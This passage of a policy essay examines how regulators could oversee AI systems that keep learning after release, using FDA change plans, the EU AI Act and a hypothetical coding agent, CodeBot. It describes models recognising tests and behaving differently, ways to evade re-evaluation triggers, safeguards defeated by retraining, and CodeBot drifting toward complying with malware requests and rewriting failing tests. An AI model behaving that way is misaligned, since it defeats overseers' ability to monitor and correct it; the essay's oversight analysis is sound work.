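Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* how the company used the plan to produce a second version.

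Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds another model that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If lung capacity is missing, the result comes from version 1 alone.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, version 1 identified 34 and version 2 identified 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Of the 217 who didn't have it, version 1 correctly ruled it out in 188 and version 2 in 191.

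The plan didn't require version 2 to be better, only that it not be much worse. If $d$ is the new version's sensitivity minus the old one's, in percentage points, the company needed good evidence that

$$d > -10$$

The estimate of $d$ was 3.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1. The whole interval is above −10, so version 2 passed. The interval also includes zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. Version 2 also passed the equivalent test for patients without the disease.

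Version 2 also had to meet the original device's targets of identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly ruling it out in more than 80% of the others. Fixed targets like these guard against small losses adding up over successive versions.

Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise. However, each time a company reuses a test set, it gets another chance to favour changes that happen to suit those patients. This matters little for one update, but a product that changed several times a day would need a steady supply of new test cases.

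### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

Fibresolve's update was locked, meaning that the company trained and tested a new version that then stayed fixed. All authorised devices seem to work this way, although it is hard to be certain. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after approval, describes devices on the market as "generally locked". The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and there is no clear known example of one that learns continuously.

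The FDA's guidance does allow for such devices. It covers changes that software makes automatically and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. A boundary is easy to test if the change is simple. Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm when its estimate of a patient's risk passes a threshold, and its software may move that threshold between 20% and 30% to suit each ward. Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, both true and false. The manufacturer can therefore test the device on a group of patients at 20% and 30%, and the numbers of true and false alarms for those patients at any setting in between must fall between the two results. Testing two settings doesn't limit the possible results in this way for a model that can change billions of weights.

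At least five in six new AI devices have no change plan, by any of three counts. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, with 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, as did the consultancy Innolitics, with 30 among 295 from 2025. Those two counts total 58 plans, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the researchers must have counted differently.

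Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. Many manufacturers may simply not expect to change their devices often enough to justify the work.

### Measuring performance while a system learns

A plan can set a clear test for each update without showing how well the device works between updates. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) cites Vokinger and colleagues (2021) for the objection that FDA guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. In its current guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers about their monitoring plans but largely lets them choose the measures.

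Chakraborty suggests tracking several measures, including calibration error, which is the average gap between the risk a model predicts and the patient's real risk:

$$ECE(t) = E\big[\,|\hat P_t(Y=1 \mid X) - P(Y=1 \mid X, t)|\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the patient data given to the model, $Y=1$ means that the patient has the outcome, such as sepsis, and $t$ is the date. Over a simulated year of use, the frequency of the outcome gradually changed. The model's calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12, but a test of how well it ranked patients by risk would have missed this, because its ranking stayed about equally good. An error of 0.12 could mean that a doctor sees a risk of 18% for a patient whose real risk is 30%.

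This was a toy example, but it shows that a device can become less accurate because its patients change, even if its software stays the same. Locking the software therefore doesn't remove the need for monitoring. Reports of harm may not reveal the problem, because *AEGIS* says a gradual decline isn't the kind of event the FDA's database records.

### The EU's exemption for planned learning

The AI Act's high-risk rules are separate from its duties for general-purpose models. They cover AI used for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

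Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to *Recital 128* in the European Commission's text of the Act, changes to such a system's algorithm and performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The provider must also describe them in its technical documentation.

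*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be, and calls the FDA's change plans the most developed model available. Without a similar standard, one provider might give the exact range within which a threshold can move, while another writes only that accuracy may improve with use.

For learning systems specifically, Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. For example, a hiring system might wrongly give low scores to graduates of one college, so the employer never hires them. If the system then learns from the performance of the people the employer did hire, its new data contains nothing to correct the mistake.

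No provider has yet had to rely on the learning exemption. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. It also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 15, for products that other EU safety law regulates at least as strictly. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

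### What counts as a planned change?

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, discusses cases that the exemption leaves unclear. In one, a retailer uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Extending it to promotion decisions, with new data and a video-analysis feature, is likely to count as a substantial modification. Routine retraining on the past year's applications, which might slightly change how the system treats different groups, is harder to classify. So is lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes neither the code nor the training data.

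Whether an update needs a new assessment depends heavily on what the first assessment covered. A provider that describes its planned changes broadly has more to assess at the start but can make more updates later without another one.

An approved update to one AI system can also cause problems in others that rely on it. For example, a hospital might use one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what its scores mean, but the other providers tested their systems with the old scores. The ward alarm may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.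 The same could happen to CodeBot if it relied on another agent that kept learning.

CERRE recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. It also suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, while weighing the extra burden. These checks would address large changes made in small steps, but only for systems that had an initial assessment to compare against. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE states that its research is independent.

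### What does a general-purpose agent lack?

The most basic difference is purpose. The FDA can tell that detecting a collapsed lung is a new use because the manufacturer sold its software for checking feeding tubes. People might use CodeBot to build a game and then a payroll system, and both would be normal uses. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose, so regulators have nothing to compare a modification against.

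The purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and the human resources department begins using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear when this becomes a high-risk use. Memory could make this even less clear if the assistant learned which candidates the managers tended to prefer and began to emphasise those candidates' qualities in its summaries. An agent might also take on such work by itself as part of a larger task.

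An agent's error rate is harder to define than a device's. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer that doctors can check against a diagnosis, and in 94.7% of the 300 cases they also had tissue from surgery. CodeBot does many kinds of work, with many different error rates. Some can be measured, such as how often it complies with requests for malware, but others depend on judgement, such as whether it should have asked before rewriting a file. A language model may also detect a test and behave differently, whereas a patient's scan looks the same whether or not the software is being tested.

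The changes are also harder to limit. A device manufacturer can list its planned updates, but CodeBot's developer can't know in advance what programmers will teach it. The developer could restrict what CodeBot may store, but a harmless-looking note can change how an agent applies its values, as Herd's example of the word "people" shows.

### Which parts of the method still work?

A developer can compare each update with a fixed version, against a pass mark set in advance, even if the product has more than one purpose. CodeBot's developer could make a separate comparison for each behaviour that matters, but the margins would have to be different. Fibresolve's margin of ten percentage points would let CodeBot's compliance with harmful requests rise from 2% to almost 12%.

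Suppose the developer instead wants evidence that compliance has risen by less than one percentage point. If the true rate is still 2%, the number of requests it needs to send to each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

where $p$ is the compliance rate and $\delta$ is the margin. This adapts the earlier sample-size formula: 1.645 replaces 1.96 because only a rise matters, and the 5% risk is now that of passing an update that is worse by the full margin. At Cursor's pace of nearly five updates a day, this would take almost 12,000 requests a day to the new versions, for just one behaviour. That is a lot of testing, but a program could do most of it.

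The rule that a device must be safe without its planned changes would also apply to CodeBot. The developer could stop the learning, or return to the approved version, and still have an acceptable product. Developers can also keep test data separate from training data, record failed updates and refuse to release them. These measures suit a product like Composer, where the developer tests each version before users get it. They suit memory less well, because a new note can take effect in the next session without a release.

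Change plans would work best where a customer gives a general-purpose agent a narrow job. If a hospital used CodeBot only to check its drug-dosing software for errors, the purpose would be clear, and testers could plant known errors and count how many CodeBot found. CodeBot's developer could then write a plan for that use, much like Fibresolve's. But the plan would not cover what the same model learned to do for other customers.

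## What would regulating ongoing learning in general-purpose AI require?

A regulator would have to decide when a developer must retest a changed system, what the developer must keep to trace and undo changes, and who is responsible for harm that a system learned to cause. Workable answers exist for systems that a company runs on its own servers, where it controls every update. They work less well for large numbers of private personal copies, and mostly fail for models that people run on their own computers.

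### What should trigger another test?

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that a system that learns continuously has no natural version numbers. Nobody can say whether CodeBot becomes a new version after a million conversations or after ten million, so a rule has to set the point. It can do this with a re-evaluation trigger, a defined event or measurement after which the developer must test the system again.

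| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute | Heavy retraining | Memory, and small updates that change a disposition | Moving the learning into memory |
| Elapsed time | Slow drift from any cause | Sudden changes between tests | Clearing the memory or restoring an old version just before the test |
| Measured change in behaviour | Drift in whatever the tests cover | Behaviour that nobody tests | Training on similar questions, or choosing a flattering baseline |
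| New tools or permissions | New powers, even if the system learned nothing | New uses of old tools | Getting approval once for a tool that can do almost anything |
| New learning mechanism | A risk of drift, before any has happened | Whatever the system learns afterwards | Presenting the mechanism as an improvement to an old feature |

A compute trigger could be separate from the legal thresholds. For example, a regulator could require a new test whenever later training adds 1% to a model's original total. The example model that started at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 6 × 10^20 a day would reach that point after 150 days. A model that started at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and learned at the same rate would go 833 days without a test, even though it is probably the more capable of the two.

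A fixed limit also goes out of date. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year to keep covering equally capable models. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

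Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to enforce, because a missed date is obvious. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. That interval may suit a system that only keeps notes, but at Cursor's pace a model would be updated about 430 times between tests. Barez suggests that evaluators state how long they expect each result to hold, which would let the interval differ between products.

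Triggers based on tools are also easy to apply, since the developer normally has to build or approve each connection. But one of OpenAI's Dots can connect to thousands of apps, and nobody will run a full evaluation for each. A regulator would have to group permissions by what they allow, such as spending money or changing live software. Even then, CodeBot might have approval to run any program and learn months later to use that permission to send email.

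Measured change in behaviour is the trigger for re-evaluation that most closely tracks what a regulator cares about, but it is also the most expensive and the most vulnerable to a model that recognises tests. It works better alongside other triggers. A developer could test the system before adding a new kind of tool or learning, compare its behaviour with the approved version's while it learns, and repeat the full evaluation after a fixed period in case the comparison missed something. A trigger based on compute would add little to this combination.

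### How far may a system move?

Barez proposes drift bounds, under which a deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If it moved too far, the developer would have to test it again. He says none of his proposals is fully developed. This one lacks, among other things, a definition of distance.

Distance between weights is the easiest to calculate, but it's a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose CodeBot's developer updates the weights every week and each update moves them by one unit. Moves in unrelated directions combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so after 26 weeks the model is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$ units from where it started. Now suppose that a tenth of each move always points towards refusing less often. That part adds up to 2.6 units, but the total distance is only

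$$\sqrt{26 \times 0.99 + 2.6^2} \approx 5.7$$

The total is about 12% larger than before, an increase that a developer could easily attribute to a busy half-year. A bound on weights would therefore have to be very tight to stop this, and would then also block a lot of harmless learning. A bound on behaviour avoids the problem if somebody has chosen the right behaviours to measure.

Barez also suggests separating "stable" components, which hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn. No such division exists in an ordinary language model, where the same weights do both jobs. A developer could freeze the original weights $W$ and train only a set of added weights $\Delta W$, as LoRA does, but each layer that uses them then calculates

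$$y = (W + \Delta W)x$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output. If $W$ pushes the output three units towards a refusal and $\Delta W$ learns to push it four units the other way, the model complies, even though nobody has touched the stable part.

The separation is more convincing if the stable part is outside the model. A fixed filter that blocks malware, or a gateway that blocks certain commands, doesn't depend on what CodeBot has learned. Ansari notes that such controls may keep working after retraining that defeats safeguards inside the model. The filter still needs updating as CodeBot changes.

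### What would a developer have to log?

Update logs would record changes to a system's memory and weights as it learned from use, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour changed. A useful memory log would include every note the system wrote, changed or deleted, with the date and the session that led to it. A useful weight log would include the training data, reward and settings for each update. The weight log would be less informative, because a list of training examples doesn't show what the model learned from them.

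Companies don't keep much of this information for long enough. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period for its business AI platform is 90 days. If CodeBot gradually became more compliant between January and June, logs with a 30-day limit would cover only the last month of that change. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data, and a strict logging rule would conflict with that promise.

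Logs may help with a further problem. Most existing monitors raise an alarm when risk passes a threshold without identifying the cause, as Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue in *CENTRY*. They propose a statistical model that watches a system in use and keeps updating its estimate of how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model:

$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}$$

Each part gets a budget, and the program restricts whichever component seems likely to exceed its own. Banerjee and Raju prove that this keeps risk within the budget under stated assumptions, but they acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how to divide the risk. Their division has no separate term for CodeBot's memory, although they say that users can add other sources. Memory would need its own term because a bad note in memory and a bad weight update require different fixes.

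### Going back to a tested version

A developer can restore earlier weights only if it has saved them. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Saving a version every week for six months would take about 5.2 terabytes, which an AI company could easily store. Saving every version at Cursor's pace, about one every five hours, would take about 350 terabytes a year, so a developer might keep only the approved version, recent versions and one from each week in between.

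Restoring the weights may leave other changes in place. Suppose a drifted version of CodeBot saved a note that it never needs to ask a particular team for permission. The restored version will read that note and may follow it, even though it would never have written it. The developer therefore needs to keep matching copies of the memory or test the old weights with the new notes. The developer also can't undo code that CodeBot has already written for customers, some of which may be running.

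Companies already have many of the tools for withdrawing a system. Ansari finds that the large providers have procedures to slow, suspend or end a customer's access and to retire old models. He thinks companies could build rollback from the tools they already use to release software.

### Which deployment-stage tools exist, and whom do they stop?

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms that work while a model is in use, such as logging requests, filtering outputs, limiting a customer's usage and confining an agent to a sealed environment. He checked them mainly against documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. Documentation can show that a feature exists, but not that it works. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

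None of the 20 is designed to measure how much a model has changed since its evaluation. The closest is a report of evaluation results, which developers can already produce but outsiders have to take on trust.

Barez's last proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators could watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need continuing access to the training data and current weights, and some way to confirm that the model they see is the one customers use. One method is to run the model inside secure hardware that issues a cryptographic statement of which model it is running. Ansari thinks this could be ready in two to three years. He expects certificates attached to each answer, or mathematical proofs that a particular model produced it, to need roughly five to ten years of research. If the model keeps learning, every update would also need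 a new entry on the list of approved versions.

The 20 mechanisms work much better against ordinary users than against the companies and governments that run the models. Ansari rates 13 as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one. Against a state that runs the model, Ansari rates none as adequate and 17 as inadequate, because almost all of them rely on the operator to report honestly and leave the controls on.

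Retraining a model can also defeat its safeguards. According to Ansari, a moderately skilled attacker can use retraining to defeat output filters that depend on the model, and a highly skilled one can also defeat its action permissions, sandbox and off-switch. Continual learning is a form of retraining, so a well-meaning developer might weaken the same safeguards by accident. It would be wise to check them after every update.

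### Who is responsible for what a system learned?

Wilf-Townsend gives an example with three parties. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent, by using the product over time, then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

The agent caused the change but did not intend it, and probably lacks the skill to detect it. The developer has the skill, but its model was fine when it was released. The software company's responsibility falls somewhere between theirs, since it chose to sell a learning product to an industry with strict rules about discrimination. If the law holds only the agent responsible, the two companies have little reason to build in safeguards. If it holds only the developer responsible, the developer may refuse to let customers' copies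 learn at all.

Wilf-Townsend argues more broadly that learning after release would give users control over important changes to models they don't understand. Today, the labs that build the most capable models both understand and control them, which makes the labs an obvious target for regulation. An insurance agent, by contrast, can't be expected to run a statistical test for discrimination after every busy week.

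Saved versions would make it easier to find the cause in this example. An investigator could give the same applications to the model as the developer released it, the product as the software company sold it, and the agent's current copy. If only the current copy discriminates, the cause lies in what happened after the sale. This doesn't settle who should pay, because the software company may have made its product far too easy to influence. And as Barez warns, the original training and later learning can interact to cause harm that neither would have caused alone.

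Intentional misuse looks simpler. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately teach a model to do something illegal. But these users may be hard to find or unable to pay for the damage, so he expects pressure to regulate how developers let their models change.

American law offers little guidance so far. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it is hard to assign responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their models. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. If courts agree, developers may also struggle to escape liability by saying that a system learned its harmful behaviour after release.

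### Should the rules apply to companies instead of models?

Some scholars would regulate AI companies' general policies and practices instead of attaching duties to particular models. For systems that keep learning, one advantage is that regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Regulators could require a company to have a competent testing team, a sound method for approving updates and a plan for stopping a bad update. Those duties would apply to every version of a system, and the company could not avoid them by storing what the system learns in memory instead of in the model's weights.

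Wilf-Townsend accepts that there are good reasons for this approach but doubts that it solves the problem. If important changes happen while people use a model, rules about the developer's conduct during development come too early to affect them. A developer with excellent procedures could still release a model that an insurance agent later spoils.

The strength of his objection depends on who controls the learning. It is weak for a product like Composer, because Cursor controls every update, so rules for the company also cover those updates. It is stronger if each customer's copy learns separately on the company's servers, though the company can still limit what the copies learn and switch the learning off. It is strongest when a customer takes the weights away, because company-level rules could then cover only the decision to release a model that can learn and the safeguards that came with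 it.

A company-level approach also gives the regulator less to check. A company can follow a well-written procedure and still produce a model that helps people write malware, so the regulator would want some tests of the models as well.

### Would the White House Accord reach learning after release?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

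Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a promise of internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", so the wording extends past release. It would cover a model that learned from its users to write better malware, or one that became more willing to write it. The promise gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor, and separately covers models that break into computer systems. It probably doesn't cover flattery or unwise refunds.

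The promise less clearly covers memory, because it refers to "models", and a note saved to memory changes the system around the model rather than the model itself. A company could monitor only a fresh copy with an empty memory and still say that it had kept the promise.

Signatories also promise to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which could let an inadequate control pass. For example, if a company's control compares each update only with the previous day's version, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works while CodeBot drifts a little further every day. An auditor would be much more useful if they could also judge whether the control was adequate.

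The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the published commitments don't require them to return after a model has changed.

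Desai argues that the accord also fails to define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and give it full access, while another could hire the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow task. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves this undefined. For a learning system, the audit terms would also have to specify whether the auditor can examine memory, training data and successive versions, or only the model as it is on the day of the audit.

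The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports. It also doesn't cover Cursor, which didn't sign it.

### Privacy, cost and models on people's own machines

Checking what a personal copy has learned may require looking at what its owner told it. CodeBot's notes could include a company's unreleased products and security weaknesses, and a personal assistant's notes could include its owner's illnesses. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies would raise privacy concerns. Ansari makes a similar point about monitoring each request, which reveals far more about users than monitoring a training run does.

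A developer can reduce the intrusion by having a program test a temporary copy, record only the scores and delete the copy without anyone reading the notes. The developer could also test only a random sample of customers' copies, but a sample is bad at finding rare problems. If one copy in a thousand has become dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one ($1 - 0.999^{300}$). Any problem a test does find is difficult to explain or repair without reading the notes.

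Small developers would spend much more on writing good tests, judging unclear answers and paying outside auditors than on computation. Running 2,400 test requests through a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or under half an hour on a single A100 at full speed. It would take longer at realistic speeds but still be cheap. A company with ten customers needs roughly the same tests as one with ten million. Desai fears that audits could become too expensive for smaller firms and wants requirements to match the risk. A regulator might let a small company rely on the model supplier's tests if it used the supplier's learning system unchanged.

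None of this works well for a model on somebody's own computer. Ansari notes that such a model has no shared monitoring system. No company can see its notes, compare its current weights with the originals or restore an earlier version, and the owner can remove any reporting software that came with the files. He suggests that regulators would have to control the hardware instead, which is a broad measure for a problem that may consist of a few bad updates.

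That leaves release as the point at which a regulator could act. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer could be required to train test copies on harmful material and report how quickly they lose their safeguards. If they lose them after an hour of cheap training, the developer should assume that some users will do the same. The results would inform the decision to publish the weights, but could not undo publication.

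### Should regulators wait?

Regulators could reasonably leave weight-based learning alone until companies deploy it widely. Wilf-Townsend says that it may never arrive or may be harmless, and that the right rules depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether personal copies will live on companies' servers or on users' computers. A law written now might require drift bounds that nobody can measure, or forbid the kinds of learning that turn out to be safest. In January 2026, Barez thought that continual learning at scale was still a long way off for the most advanced models, and that there was time to prepare.

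Ansari describes a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier for "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only when software can do enough of the work to make compliance affordable. Checking a million personal copies is impractical today, but might become practical if automated testers became much cheaper.

These arguments are strongest for personal copies with changing weights, which hardly anybody uses. They are weak for memory, which is already widely used, and for frequent retraining of shared models, which Cursor already does. Waiting also has a downside, because if companies don't save logs and old versions now, investigators will have nothing to compare with when something goes wrong. Wilf-Townsend himself thinks the last few years of AI are a warning against assuming a technology will never get good enough to matter.

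A regulator could therefore require records and rollback soon, and wait to set numerical limits on drift until sandbox tests show which limits make sense. It could also write the trigger for new learning mechanisms into law in advance. The trigger would apply only once a company introduced such a mechanism, so it would impose little burden if Wilf-Townsend's doubts proved correct.

### Six months with CodeBot

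Suppose a regulator approves CodeBot in January, when it complies with 2% of harmful requests, and applies these rules:

- The developer compares every weight update with the approved version, sending 10,000 harmful requests to each. It may release the update only with good evidence that compliance has risen by less than one percentage point.
- Each month it tests temporary copies of the memories of 300 randomly chosen customers, with eight harmful requests for each.
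- It repeats the full evaluation before adding a new kind of permission or learning, and after six months in any case.
- It keeps logs for a year and saves every version it releases.
- The January version remains the baseline, even after a later evaluation. Otherwise compliance could rise by almost a point each time the baseline moved.

Start with a CodeBot that has memory and fixed weights. By March, 1% of customers have a note in their files saying that their team's security requests are always legitimate. With that note, CodeBot complies with half of all harmful requests. Its average rate across customers is

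$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 50\% \approx 2.5\%$$

This is well within the one-point margin, so the average is of little use, and the results for individual customers are more informative. A copy with the note complies with four or more of its eight requests about 64% of the time, while an unaffected copy would almost never do so. The monthly sample has roughly an 85% chance of including at least one copy that fails this badly, rising to about 98% over two months.

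The developer asks the affected customer for permission to read the notes and finds the one that caused the problem. According to the log, CodeBot wrote it after a programmer objected to a refusal. The developer deletes it, searches other customers' files for similar notes and stops CodeBot from saving general judgements about whether requests are legitimate. The developer looks responsible for any harm here, since its own software wrote the note. That might be different if a customer had typed the note in to get malware.

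In April the developer wants CodeBot to release code directly to customers' live servers. This is a new kind of permission, so the full evaluation comes first. The evaluation tests CodeBot with realistic notes, because an agent that has learned to hurry could do much more damage with this permission. By the end of June CodeBot has saved millions of notes, but its training computation hasn't changed.

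In a second version of the same six months, the developer also updates the model's weights every week, using a billion tokens a day from customers' sessions. The new learning mechanism triggers a full evaluation before the first update. The developer might also rehearse the learning in a sandbox at this stage, but in this scenario the rehearsal would find nothing.

Satisfied users then teach CodeBot to refuse slightly less often, and its rate of harmful compliance rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The first few updates will probably pass because the rise is small. The chance that at least one update has failed is about 15% by week 4, 61% by week 6 and 96% by week 8. The true rate in week 8 would be 2.8%, still below the limit of 3%. If the developer had sent only 2,400 requests to each version, about one harmless update in five would also have failed, blocking around five in six months.

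Testing takes little compute here because all the customers share one model. Sending 10,000 requests to both versions takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP a week, a thousandth of the compute used for the week's training. A compute trigger set at 1% of a starting total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not have required a test until day 150, in late May.

When an update fails, the developer holds it back and looks through the logs. The previous week's version passed, but it contains most of the same drift, so the developer restores the January weights and tests them with customers' current notes. The developer then changes the reward so that complying with a harmful request counts as a failure, and restarts the model's learning. Customers lose several weeks of improvements, and some complain.

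The weekly comparison covers only harmful requests. If the same updates had also made CodeBot more likely to rewrite tests that its code fails, nobody would have measured this before the full evaluation at the end of June, unless the April permission or a customer's complaint had led somebody to check.
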